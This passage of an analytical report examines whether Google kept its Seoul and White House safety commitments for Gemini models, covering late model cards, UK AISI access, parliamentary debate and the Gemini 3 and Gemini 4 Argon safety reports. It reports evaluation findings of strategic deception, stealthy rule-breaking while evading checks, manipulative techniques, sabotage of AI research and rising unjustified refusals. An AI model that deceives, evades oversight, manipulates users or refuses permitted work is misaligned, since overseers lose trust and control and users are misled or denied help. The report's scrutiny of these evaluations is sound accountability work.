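| Seoul, paragraph VIII | "Explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing risks | None given |
| White House, commitment 1 | "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" | For "all major public releases" within scope |
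| White House, commitment 6 | "publish reports for all new significant model public releases" within scope | None given |

Paragraph I is the only Seoul promise in the table that sets a deadline. It required Google to assess the risks before deployment, but Google never agreed in these texts to publish anything by a particular date.

Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly falls under both sets of promises. The Seoul commitments apply to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Google introduced the model with charts showing it ahead of its rivals. The White House commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples of that frontier were GPT-4, Claude 2 and other 2023 models, which Gemini 2.5 Pro easily surpassed. It is less clear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each release, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first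 on a public leaderboard, so there is a good case that it qualifies under either reading.

The change of president in January 2025 also did not end the American promises, at least on their own terms, because the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### Google's reply

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was keeping its public commitments, including those it made at Seoul. The spokesperson said that the company's models undergo rigorous safety checks "as part of our development process", including by UK AISI and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Nolan received much the same statement. The parts the two outlets quoted did not address the three demands.

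The company newly disclosed to TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and a group of outside experts that included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it said UK AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

Most people would take "safety checks" during a "development process" to mean checks done before the public gets the product. Given this admission, the statement is accurate only if development continued while people were already using the model. Google could reasonably say that it did, since it kept changing Gemini 2.5 Pro until the stable version in June, but someone who read only the statement would probably have got the order of events wrong.

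### When is a model deployed?

The Seoul commitments define "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not deployment. In April, Tulsee Doshi of Google had treated the March version as an experiment that came before the real launch. The letter's signatories answered that once anyone on the internet can use a model, it "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

The signatories have the better argument. The current version of Google's own Frontier Safety Framework lets the company skip an assessment before an external deployment to a small group of trusted testers. That exception would be unnecessary if deployment began only with the stable version, because a small trial would not count as deployment. The White House commitments don't depend on the meaning of "deployment", because they apply to "public releases", whatever a company calls them.

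Google's position has some merit for small trials. A company that lets fifty outside researchers try a model has made it available, but not in the way most people fear, and a rule that treated this as full deployment would discourage cautious trials. But Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to all its free users within four days. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, compared this to a carmaker asking the public for feedback when the brakes fail.

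Much of the dispute about timing depends on what counts as deployment. If Google deployed the model on 25 March, it did so before publishing any safety results and before UK AISI had seen the model. If it deployed the model on 17 June, when the stable version came out, it had already published the model card and the dangerous capability results, and UK AISI may well have had the model by then.

The complaint about disclosing government involvement doesn't depend on the definition. On 17 June, Google still hadn't told the public whether any government had tested the model.

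### Did Google assess the risks before release?

Google says it did, but it gave no dates for its tests, so no outsider can check.

PauseAI argued that Google had violated the "spirit" of paragraph I by publishing its first safety report almost a month after public release and by leaving out external testing. It did not claim a literal breach. Some of the letter's defenders went further and took the late report as a sign that Google had not tested the model thoroughly.

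A late report is weak evidence of late testing. A company can finish its tests in March and then spend three weeks writing them up and getting approval from its lawyers.

Paragraph I also covers outside evaluations, but loosely. Companies "should" consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators, their home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". The letter's signatories described this as a commitment to conduct safety tests before deployment with input from independent evaluators, though they kept the words "as appropriate". Considering the results of outside tests is a weaker duty than arranging for outsiders to do them.

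Britain was also probably not Google's home government in this sense. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. Britain could be the home government of Google DeepMind, which is in London, but the two British documents don't make clear which company signed. The press release lists both names, while AGORA's copy of the commitments lists only "Google". The wording therefore probably did not require Google to give the model to UK AISI before release.

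British ministers had good reason to expect access to models before release anyway. After the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told MPs that the government had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing", according to a UK Parliament transcript. Fortune reported that Google had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini. At the time of the Seoul summit, a technology department spokesperson said its agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. But the Seoul text has no clear rule on whether a government institute gets a model before the public does.

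The order of testing and release matters. If UK AISI had found in April that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave serious help with a biological weapon, Google could have added safeguards or withdrawn the model, but people would already have had access to it for weeks. A test before release might have prevented that.

Even if UK AISI had no early access, other outsiders could have had it, contrary to what some critics concluded. A company can hire a small testing firm under a confidentiality agreement weeks before a launch, and may find that easier than dealing with a government. TIME gave no dates for the work of Apollo Research, Dreadnode or Vaultis. It is also unclear whether the American institute tested the model. Fortune had asked Google about this in April and got no answer.

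Whether Google broke paragraph I therefore depends on facts it hasn't published, chiefly when it ran its own tests and when outsiders got access to the model. Releasing the model before UK AISI had access to it went against the spirit of the paragraph, but probably not its wording.

### Did Google report publicly?

TIME and Nolan both wrote that the companies at Seoul had promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments, but this combines two promises. The phrase "publicly report" comes from the opening text, where it applies to capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. The April card briefly covered all three.

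Risk assessments come under paragraph VII, on public transparency. Google can argue that it met this paragraph by publishing its Frontier Safety Framework, since the companies had agreed to publish such a policy to show how they kept the commitments. The UK government's summary supports this reading, because it refers to transparency about companies' "approaches to frontier AI safety" and not about each model. Companies may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

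But a company that must be open about how it carries out paragraph I must presumably say something about the assessments themselves. A policy describes what a company intends to test, but judging whether a particular model is dangerous requires the results. Google published its results on 28 April, so it complied even on this stricter reading, although late.

The American promise is more specific, though it also sets no deadline. Under commitment 6, a model's report should include the company's safety evaluations, as far as it can responsibly publish them, and the results of adversarial testing. The April card fell short of this, and Google supplied the missing results only in the later documents.

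Fortune quoted Kevin Bankston, the AI governance adviser who called the April card "meager", as saying that Google had also pledged to follow a code of conduct adopted by the G7 countries. Like the letter's signatories, he objected to late publication, which the wording of the Seoul and White House promises does not quite forbid. Google published the reports it had promised, and the texts did not require it to do so at launch. But the public needs safety information most when a model is new, so the five-week wait for the most important results defeated much of the purpose of publishing them.

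### Did Google say whether governments had tested the model?

The strongest charge concerns paragraph VIII, under which companies have to explain how outsiders such as governments take part, "if at all", in assessing the risks of their models. Google could therefore have complied by writing that no government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google left government testing out of the April model card. In the addition of 28 April, it mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them or saying whether they included a government. The June technical report did not provide this information either, according to PauseAI's timeline. Fortune had asked about the British and American institutes in April, but Google did not answer publicly until TIME covered the letter on 29 August, 157 days after the release.

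Google could still argue that it merely explained itself late, since Paragraph VIII has no deadline. It could also argue that the paragraph calls for a general account of how it works with outsiders, not a separate one for every model. Both readings are possible, but they would require very little of Google. It published three documents about the model but declined to answer when a journalist asked the question the promise covers, so it was not explaining how governments are involved.

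Nothing in Google's statements suggests that UK AISI asked the company not to disclose the institute's role, and Google named the institute when it launched Gemini 3 three months later. Such a request might have excused Google's silence.

PauseAI was therefore justified in writing that Google had "explicitly" violated paragraph VIII, at least for the period up to the end of August. Google partly remedied the violation by telling TIME who some of the testers were and that UK AISI had become involved late, but the public still did not learn what any of them had tested or found.

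### Zach Stein-Perlman's objections

Soon after the letter appeared, Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher who has tracked developers' safety practices, objected to both its accusation and its demands in an online discussion.

He pointed out that neither the promise to "publicly report" nor the American promise to publish reports has a deadline, so Google had not necessarily broken either one. The reply was that people reasonably take a promise to mean more than its literal words. When a restaurant promises to tell customers about allergens, for example, they expect to be told before they eat. If Google had wanted a delay of up to two months, it could have said so when it signed. This is a good argument about what Google owed the public, but anyone making it has to accept that the text has no deadline.

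Stein-Perlman also thought other companies were doing far worse. He ranked Google no lower than third for publishing test results, well ahead of Meta and xAI. Defenders of the letter answered that British politicians had a natural interest in the one leading developer headquartered in Britain, and that Google DeepMind had a better reputation to lose than Meta or xAI. These points explain why PauseAI chose its target but don't make Google's conduct any worse, and a reader of the letter alone could easily have thought Google was unusually secretive.

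His most interesting objection was about what the public should ask for. He believed that most of the danger comes from models a company uses internally, perhaps for months, before anyone outside can try them, which would make public release a rather arbitrary time for a report. Suppose a developer starts using a new model to write much of its own software in January and starts selling the model in June. From a report in June, the public would learn nothing about the five months in which the model could have planted a flaw in the company's systems.

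One answer was that openness about public releases is still better than none, and that Google had promised openness about external deployment, not internal use. The second part is mistaken, because under paragraph I of the Seoul commitments companies are to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle" and, as appropriate, "before and during training". *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) discusses this wording together with the passage in paragraph VII under which companies should share what they can't publish with trusted actors, including their home governments. So the commitments already cover some of what Stein-Perlman wanted. The letter's signatories could have asked Google about its internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro but didn't.

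He also worried that a rule requiring reports on launch day would lead companies to rush their tests and make safety staff work on the wrong things. He preferred a limit of about a month after release. By that standard, Google's first card was on time and its results on dangerous capabilities were three days late. His worry has some force for a company that is still testing, but less for Google, which said it had finished its tests before release and only had to write them up. A defender of the letter replied that the real complaint was what the report's date implied about testing, which again depends on the unpublished facts.

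During the exchange, Stein-Perlman apologised for criticising the letter without having read everything. He agreed that, on balance, Google DeepMind had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5, but added that perhaps he just didn't care much about those particular commitments. His position is fair, because breaking a promise doesn't always do much harm, and this promise may not have been the most important one.

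### The case in Parliament

On 24 June 2025, before the parliamentarians' letter, an MP asked in Parliament whether the technology secretary would talk to Google about its compliance with the Seoul commitments. In a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the junior minister Feryal Clark wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was in regular contact with the major developers.

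A question on 2 July asked more directly what assessment the minister had made of Google's compliance in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark repeated her earlier answer almost word for word, according to Parallel Parliament. She also welcomed Google's recently published framework and what she called its plans to publish safety cases, but did not say whether Google had complied. Parallel Parliament shows the same reply to another question that day, about how the government would make all the companies honour their promises.

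Viscount Colville of Culross, who later signed the letter, raised the case in the House of Lords on 21 July. He said that Google and other companies had agreed at Bletchley not to release frontier models without a "safety card" explaining how they had been tested and by whom. The companies made their commitments at the Seoul summit, and those commitments are weaker than he described. Colville asked whether the case added to the pressure for a legal duty to test, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the exchange. Lord Vallance, the science minister, did not correct the claim about Bletchley, and talked about the work of UK AISI without mentioning Google.

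After the letter, the signatories used Parliament more to argue for regulation in general than to pursue Google. Iqbal Mohamed, one of the 14 MPs, opened a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 and thanked PauseAI for helping him prepare. In his opening speech (Parallel Parliament, 2025), he complained that UK AISI relied on companies' "good will" and called for an AI bill. He did not mention Gemini 2.5 Pro, but he praised Hassabis for the work on protein structures that won a Nobel prize.

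Meanwhile, the government was strengthening its ties with the company. In an answer published on Parallel Parliament in December 2025, a minister described a non-binding memorandum between the technology department and Google DeepMind that included deeper collaboration with UK AISI. According to a further answer on the site in February 2026, the two would also exchange more technical information about frontier capabilities and emerging security risks.

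Google had by then given UK AISI access to Gemini 3 before its release. In January 2026 a parliamentarian cited this and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament. If the government won't tell the public which models it has tested, people have to rely on the companies for that information, which is a strong reason to take paragraph VIII seriously.

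In a short Lords debate on AI regulation in June 2026, several speakers cited a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners and had given to UK AISI for testing. Lord Young of Acton thought this showed that companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a counterexample, since Google had a similar incentive and still released the model before UK AISI received it. Lord Tarassenko wanted to make UK AISI an independent body in law. Lord McNally, who had signed the letter to Hassabis, asked for a committee of both Houses to examine a draft AI bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

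After another AI incident, the House of Commons science committee asked the government whether ministers still believed that companies' voluntary commitments were sufficient, or were considering new legal requirements.

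## The safety reports for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google published its safety documents more promptly after the parliamentarians' letter. The model card for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 18 November 2025, the day the model was released to the public, and Google published a separate safety report that month. Later models also had a model card in the month of their release. But between the release of Gemini 3 Pro and August 2026, Google released at least four Gemini models without their own safety reports.

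| Model | First access | Model card | Own safety report | Pages | External testers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | November 2025 | Card 8, report 25 | UK AISI, Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, in the launch post only |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | February 2026 | None | Card only | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | May 2026 | None | Card 7 | None |
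| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | July 2026 | None | Card only | None |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | August 2026 | Yes, after the card | Card and report | None in the card |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | None | Card only | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 for vetted defenders, 13 October for others | 13 October 2026 | October 2026 | Card 14, report 217 | Report has sections on external testing |

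The exact card dates come from Google DeepMind's index, which gives the day Google published or last updated each card, so an earlier version of a card could have existed before its listed date. The release date of 3.8 Flash comes from Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*.

Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* suggests judging such documents by whether an outside reader can get from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, and from there to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If the reader can't, they have only a summary of the company's own judgement.

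### The Gemini 3 Pro card

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports mixed safety results, although it says the new model outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro "across both safety and tone". Violations of the content policies in text fell by 10.4 percentage points, and the tone of refusals improved by 7.9. But violations rose by 3.1 points in answers about images and by 0.2 in languages other than English. The model also refused harmless requests more often, by 3.7 points.

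Google reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found that nearly all the losses were either false alarms or not egregious. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google reported only the changes, without the starting rates.

The card names two main risks. One is jailbreaks, where Google claimed an improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro but called the problem unsolved. The other is that the model may behave worse as a conversation gets longer.

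In the launch post, Google had based "most secure" on less sycophancy, more resistance to prompt injection and better protection against misuse for cyberattacks. The card has no figure for any of them. Its score for tone measures how the model words a refusal, so it doesn't show whether the model would praise a user's bad business plan.

### The Gemini 3 Pro safety report

The longer document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), has 25 numbered pages and concludes that the model reached no Critical Capability Level. It applies version 3 of the framework, from September 2025, which redefined the levels. The cyber level used for Gemini 2.5 Pro required a model to cut the cost of serious attacks to a tenth or less, while the one used for Gemini 3 Pro required it to help with such attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

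Harm is a better concern than cost, but without a number, it is harder for an outsider to argue with Google about whether harm is "severe" than about whether costs fell tenfold.

#### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro with multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and red teaming by experts. The model improved significantly on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, but showed no significant change on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The experts tried to get more from the model than they could find on the web, but it mostly saved them time. Its answers on nuclear topics were generally accurate and usable but contained little that was new.

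Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did practical laboratory work with either AI help or the internet alone. This is the right kind of experiment, because a model can do well on written questions without helping anyone do laboratory work. But the trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro, not Gemini 3 Pro, and Google did not report the results.

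Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for these weapons, and for a while Google could not rule out that it had also reached the Critical Capability Level. Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the alert threshold, even though it clearly beat Deep Think on one group of biology questions. Google said the updated framework was better calibrated to real harm. That may well be true, but it means the lower rating is at least partly due to the new threshold, and nobody outside Google can tell how Gemini 3 Pro would have rated under the old one.

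#### Cyber attacks

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 through shortcuts Google had not intended, but Google's experts counted them because they thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

That put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold. Google argued that it was still below the Critical Capability Level, largely because it solved none of 13 newer challenges from start to finish. These challenges simulate whole attacks, beginning with reconnaissance.

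The score of zero out of 13 does not show how far the model got, because Google did not report partial progress. A model that completed every stage but the last would get the same score as one that failed at the start. Google called the results preliminary and said it hoped to publish more later.

The comparison with the older models isn't exact either, as Google acknowledged. Gemini 3 Pro had web search and other extra tools, but it had 75 attempts at each challenge, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100. A challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

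To decide what the scores meant, Google had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the previous 15 years. It asked one or two experts about each attack to estimate how much each phase had cost the attackers and how much of it AI might automate. This is a sensible way to connect test scores with real harm, but Google did not publish the estimates.

#### Harmful manipulation

Google had not reported on this area for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It recruited 610 people online. Some discussed a topic with an AI model, and the others read flash cards with common arguments. Google then measured how much their opinions had changed and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both did better than the flash cards on most measures and did not differ significantly from each other.

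In simulated conversations, however, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when it was told only to help the user reach a decision. Google saw no evidence that the techniques made the model more persuasive, and the Critical Capability Level depends on persuasion. But a user may reasonably object to manipulation even if it doesn't work, and Google left this increase out of the model card.

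#### Automating AI research

Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same as the Gemini 2.5 models on three of five tasks from RE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, and roughly twice as high on the other two. Google wrote that the overall score was "substantially below" the alert threshold, but did not give the score or the threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported the score three months later. Gemini 3 Pro had averaged 1.04 on a scale that Google set by human performance, which would put it about level with the human solutions. Google could still be right, since five tasks of a few hours each are a small part of a researcher's job. But the threshold must be far above the human solutions on these tasks, and readers couldn't have known that in November.

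#### Stealth and situational awareness

Google's last group of tests covered the abilities a model would need to undermine human control. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can resolve more complaints by breaking rules, as long as it avoids occasional checks. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of the four stealth challenges and three of the eleven challenges on understanding its own situation.

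Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved two of five and two of 11, so there was no clear overall gain. Google DeepMind wrote that the new model scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro in many cases, and much lower on one stealth challenge, where lower scores are better. But Google mentioned five stealth tests in one part of the report and four in another, and did not explain why one was missing.

### What the outside testers found

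Google named four outside organisations in the launch post, but in the safety report it attributed their results to "third party evaluator(s)", so readers cannot tell whether one organisation or several did a given test. Google said in the report that the testers chose their own methods and worked on an earlier, similar version of the model.

Their findings, as Google summarised them, were:

- On chemical and biological weapons, the model could save time for people with technical training. It was of little use to others and sometimes hindered them.
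- On radiological and nuclear weapons, its potential for misuse was "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.
- On hacking, it was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but still struggled with hard ones.
- On extremism and harm to democracy, about 75,000 prompts produced few overtly harmful answers.
- On sabotaging AI research, it was more capable than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage.
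- On deception, it had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances".

The finding on deception is the least flattering in the report. Google's experts accepted that users might encounter deception in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth. That is a reasonable argument about catastrophic risk, but it is less reassuring to a company that wants an assistant to report truthfully on what it has done. Google did not mention the finding in the launch post or the model card.

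Apollo specialises in testing models for deception and Dreadnode in AI and hacking, so they probably did the tests in those areas. The report gives no indication of what Vaultis did, or of what UK AISI did with its early access to the model. Google had made progress since the summer by naming the testers at launch. But the names are mainly useful to outsiders when the report also gives each tester's results, because outsiders can then ask the tester whether the summary is fair.

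Google also claimed in the launch post that Gemini 3 had undergone its most comprehensive set of safety evaluations. The report supports this claim fairly well. Google added the manipulation study and the simulated attacks, and its account of the tests is longer than the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google dropped some older hacking tests, but said they added little to the ones it kept.

The report gives almost no support to the claim that Gemini 3 was the most secure model. Google described its layers of defence against prompt injection but did not report how often prompt injections or jailbreaks succeeded. Outsiders could check the claim only by attacking the models themselves, as Gray Swan did.

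### Borrowed results, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash

A July 2026 remark that Gemini 3.5 had no document comparable to Gemini 3's 26-page safety report was accurate. The 26 pages are a cover and 25 numbered pages. At the end of that month, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed a full report only for Gemini 3 Pro.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) has three short paragraphs on dangerous capabilities and refers readers to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card for details. That card refers them to the report on Gemini 3 Pro for "more details on our evaluations". Google wrote that report three months before it released 3.1 Pro, so it contains no results for 3.1 Pro or 3.5 Flash.

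#### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in full, mostly in its Deep Think mode. The average score on the AI research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27. In one task, the model cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro also succeeded almost every time on three challenges about understanding its own situation that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google still placed the model below the alert thresholds in every area except hacking, where it reported "an increase in cyber capabilities" but gave no score.

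In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google had run the tests "but we don't get details". This is a little harsh, since Google gave some scores for AI research, but it is fair about hacking, the one area where the model had passed an alert threshold and where readers most needed a number.

#### Why Google reuses results

Google explained in the 3.1 Pro card that if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the Critical Capability Level. The threshold therefore works as a safety margin, and repeating every test for each small update would be wasteful.

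The assumption no longer holds once a model has passed the alert threshold. Gemini had passed it for hacking with 2.5 Pro, so Google ran extra hacking tests on 3.5 Flash and its successor, 3.6 Flash. For both, it published only the conclusion that the model remained below the Critical Capability Level.

For everything else, Google relied on 3.1 Pro, which it called its "most generally capable" model. By July, that description was doubtful. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports that the new model beat 3.1 Pro on all ten benchmark scores. It scored 63.9% to 3.1 Pro's 42.6% on a test of machine learning engineering, and 49% to 12% on a test of long programming tasks. Google chose these benchmarks and may have left out some on which 3.1 Pro did better. But machine learning engineering is close to one of the abilities the framework covers, and a jump of 21 points needs more explanation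 than a statement that there was no "material" increase.

#### Gemini 3.7 Flash

In August 2026, Google tested Gemini 3.7 Flash directly, and the result shows why relying on another model's results is risky. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which 3.1 Pro had not. Google DeepMind reported that some experts had obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios they tested. Google judged the model still below the Critical Capability Level because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it towards certain details.

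Google had released 3.6 Flash a month earlier, based on 3.1 Pro's results. That newer model may have been above the alert threshold without anyone outside Google knowing.

Google also wrote a separate safety report for 3.7 Flash, but it was late again. In the first version of the model card, Google DeepMind promised that the report would follow "shortly", and a later version linked to it. Meanwhile, people were already using the model. *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* announced that Gemini Spark, an assistant that works around the clock and can draft emails, would switch to the model that day. Spark was available to subscribers in more than 160 countries.

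#### Gemini 3.8 Flash

By September, Google DeepMind had less room to rely on an earlier model's results, because 3.7 Flash had passed two alert thresholds. Yet *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relied on the results for 3.7 Flash and did not mention extra tests on hacking or weapons. It reported only that the company's assessments had found no meaningful new capabilities. By the company's own reasoning about safety margins, readers had the most reason to want new figures for this release.

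#### Content safety in small steps

The cards also report changes in ordinary content safety, each measured in percentage points against an earlier model. Lower is better in every column except tone.

| Model and comparison | Text | Other languages | Images | Tone | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Pro against 2.5 Pro | -10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 | +7.9 | +3.7 |
| 3.1 Pro against 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | -0.33 | +0.02 | -0.08 |
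| 3.5 Flash against 3 Flash | -3.9 | -2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash against 3.5 Flash | -1.35 | -5.45 | 0 | -3.31 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash against 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | -0.48 | 0 | -0.47 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash against 3.7 Flash | -0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

Google's summaries tend to be more favorable than the scores justify. Google wrote that 3.1 Pro "outperforms" 3 Pro on safety and tone, although two of the three safety scores got slightly worse and tone barely changed. Violations in other languages fell by 5.45 points with 3.6 Flash, which Google presented as outperforming the previous model. Two releases later, these violations rose by 5.4 points, and Google wrote that safety had "regressed slightly".

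Unjustified refusals rose with each of the four Flash models from 3.5 to 3.8. Each increase was small, and each card described the refusals as low, so a reader who saw one card at a time would not have noticed the trend. The increases total about three points, but only roughly, because Google kept changing its tests.

### Gemini 4 Argon: the limited release and the report

Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a group of vetted cyber defenders on 30 September 2026. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reported that paying API customers and Google AI Ultra subscribers would get access next. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* quoted Google as promising wider access "as soon as possible", without a date.

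Wider access began on 13 October, which is also the model card's date in the index. Google's safety report is dated only October 2026, but it very probably came out with Dragan and Popa's post on the model's safety, which was published on the 13th.

Most people could therefore read the report as soon as they could use the model. This was a clear improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose results on dangerous capabilities came 34 days after its release.

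The vetted defenders had the model for 13 days before Google published its model card. They are a small group of professionals who can ask Google about the risks privately, so the delay probably did them little harm. But a safety report is also for people who never use the model and might be harmed by its misuse, and 30 September was the date that mattered for them.

### What Google found

In the report's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes in his review, Google wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". "Unmitigated" means without safeguards. Two of the thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, for cyber attacks and for help with biological weapons. The third is the lower Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's ability to evade human oversight.

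Gemini 3 Pro had been well short of this, as the results over eleven months show.

| Area | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Below alert threshold | Below alert threshold | Alert threshold reached | Google cannot rule out that it approaches the critical level (biological) |
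| Cyber attacks | Alert threshold reached | Alert threshold reached | Alert threshold reached | Google cannot rule out that it approaches the critical level |
| Harmful manipulation | Below alert threshold | Below alert threshold | Below alert threshold | Not flagged in the summary |
| Automating AI research | Below alert threshold | Below alert threshold | Below alert threshold | Not flagged in the summary |
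| Stealth and situational awareness | Critical level not reached | Below alert threshold | Tracked level not reached | Google cannot rule out that it approaches the tracked level |

Google said, with odd caution, that it could not rule out that Argon was *approaching* a critical capability level (CCL). In the Gemini 3 Pro report, it had said it would label a model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" if the evidence left that open, and would then add safeguards as if the model had reached the level. Read literally, the statement about Argon is weaker, and it could have applied to Gemini 3.7 Flash too, since an alert threshold exists to flag a model that is getting close. But Google also reported a "significant step up" in capability and new safeguards in response, so it probably meant that Argon might already be at the critical levels, which is how Mowshowitz understood it.

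The finding on cyber attacks applies most directly to the version that defenders received, because Google had removed its cyber guardrails. The limited release still wasn't reckless, because defenders need a model that can find serious flaws so they can fix them before criminals find them. Google said Argon had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use around the world.

The report also has three assessments that Google had not published before. The first covers how far AI has automated research inside Google DeepMind. According to the headings in the table of contents, Google found no significant acceleration of research as a whole. Some parts are becoming automated, but humans remain involved. The second assessment covers the risk that people lose control of a model, and the third covers Argon's tendencies, such as cheating on a task. The report also describes how Google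 monitors the model while it works.

The results for everyday use were mostly good. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Argon made things up less than a third as often as the model Google compared it with, and gave better answers about physical and mental health. It was also less likely to keep working on a task it could not complete.

The chapters on weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation each have a section on outside testing, and the report also has a general section on independent testers. The Gemini 3 Pro report did the same but gave the results less space.

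### Mowshowitz's review

Mowshowitz welcomed the length of the 14-page and 217-page documents. "This is The Way," he wrote, joking that it also meant a lot of new reading. Google said it wrote so much because the risks of fast-improving models call for more openness with the public.

He was less happy with the report's content, which he found frustrating because it often concentrated on the wrong details. When it gave scores, he often "had no way to tell what they meant". Readers can't tell whether a score of 60% on a hacking test, for instance, is alarming or trivial unless they know how hard the tasks are, what a skilled person would score and at what point Google would act. The Gemini 3 Pro report had the same weakness when it placed the model "substantially below" an unstated threshold. A longer report doesn't solve this problem, and may make it worse if the few numbers that matter become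 harder to find.

He also found the layout of Google's table of thresholds sloppy and confusing, and he wanted more detail on the safeguards, which Google kept vague to protect trade secrets. The second complaint is harder to satisfy, because a precise description of a filter would help people get around it as well as helping competitors. Google could avoid most of that risk by publishing how often the filters fail without revealing their designs.

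More serious is his charge that Google switched its comparison between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro so that Argon always won.

Such a switch can be innocent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the last large model before Argon, while 3.8 Flash was the most recent one, and Google may not have run every test on both. But suppose a new model makes 10 errors, the last large model made 8 and the latest small one made 15. A company that picks its comparison after seeing the results can truthfully report one-third fewer errors than the small model, and readers can't detect the choice without the large model's score. The document is 217 pages long, so Google could easily have removed the suspicion by printing both models' scores in every row.

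Mowshowitz's broadest worry was that Google, like its competitors, increasingly runs many tests and then makes an overall judgement about whether the model is safe enough. He thought this works in a company with a strong safety culture and "utterly fails" in one that merely wants to look safe. He considered the three leading developers' decisions reasonable so far, but noted that none of them would commit to anything firm. A fixed threshold lets outsiders see when a company has crossed a limit it set in advance, although a developer can train a model to stay just below the threshold or, as Google did in 2025, revise the definition.

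The report lets outsiders check more than any earlier Gemini document did, particularly on dangerous capabilities. Google's admission that it cannot rule out serious risks is also easier to believe than a favourable result would be, because Google had little to gain from exaggerating the risks. The launch claim about Argon's resistance to indirect prompt injection is harder to check. Google compared Argon only with 3.8 Flash in its summary, and outsiders can no longer test Argon against Gemini 3 Pro because Google has shut that model down.

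## What the late reports did to trust in Google's safety claims

Critics thought the late reports had damaged trust in Google. The parliamentarians' letter called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", according to Fortune (2025). PauseAI argued that the international AI summits would also lose legitimacy if nobody held Google to account. But these people had set out to criticise Google, so their statements are weak evidence of what customers or the wider public thought.

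Ratings by outside experts provide a partial check. In the one that covers safety in the most detail, Google's overall grade rose in the year after the late model card.

### Google's grades on the AI Safety Index

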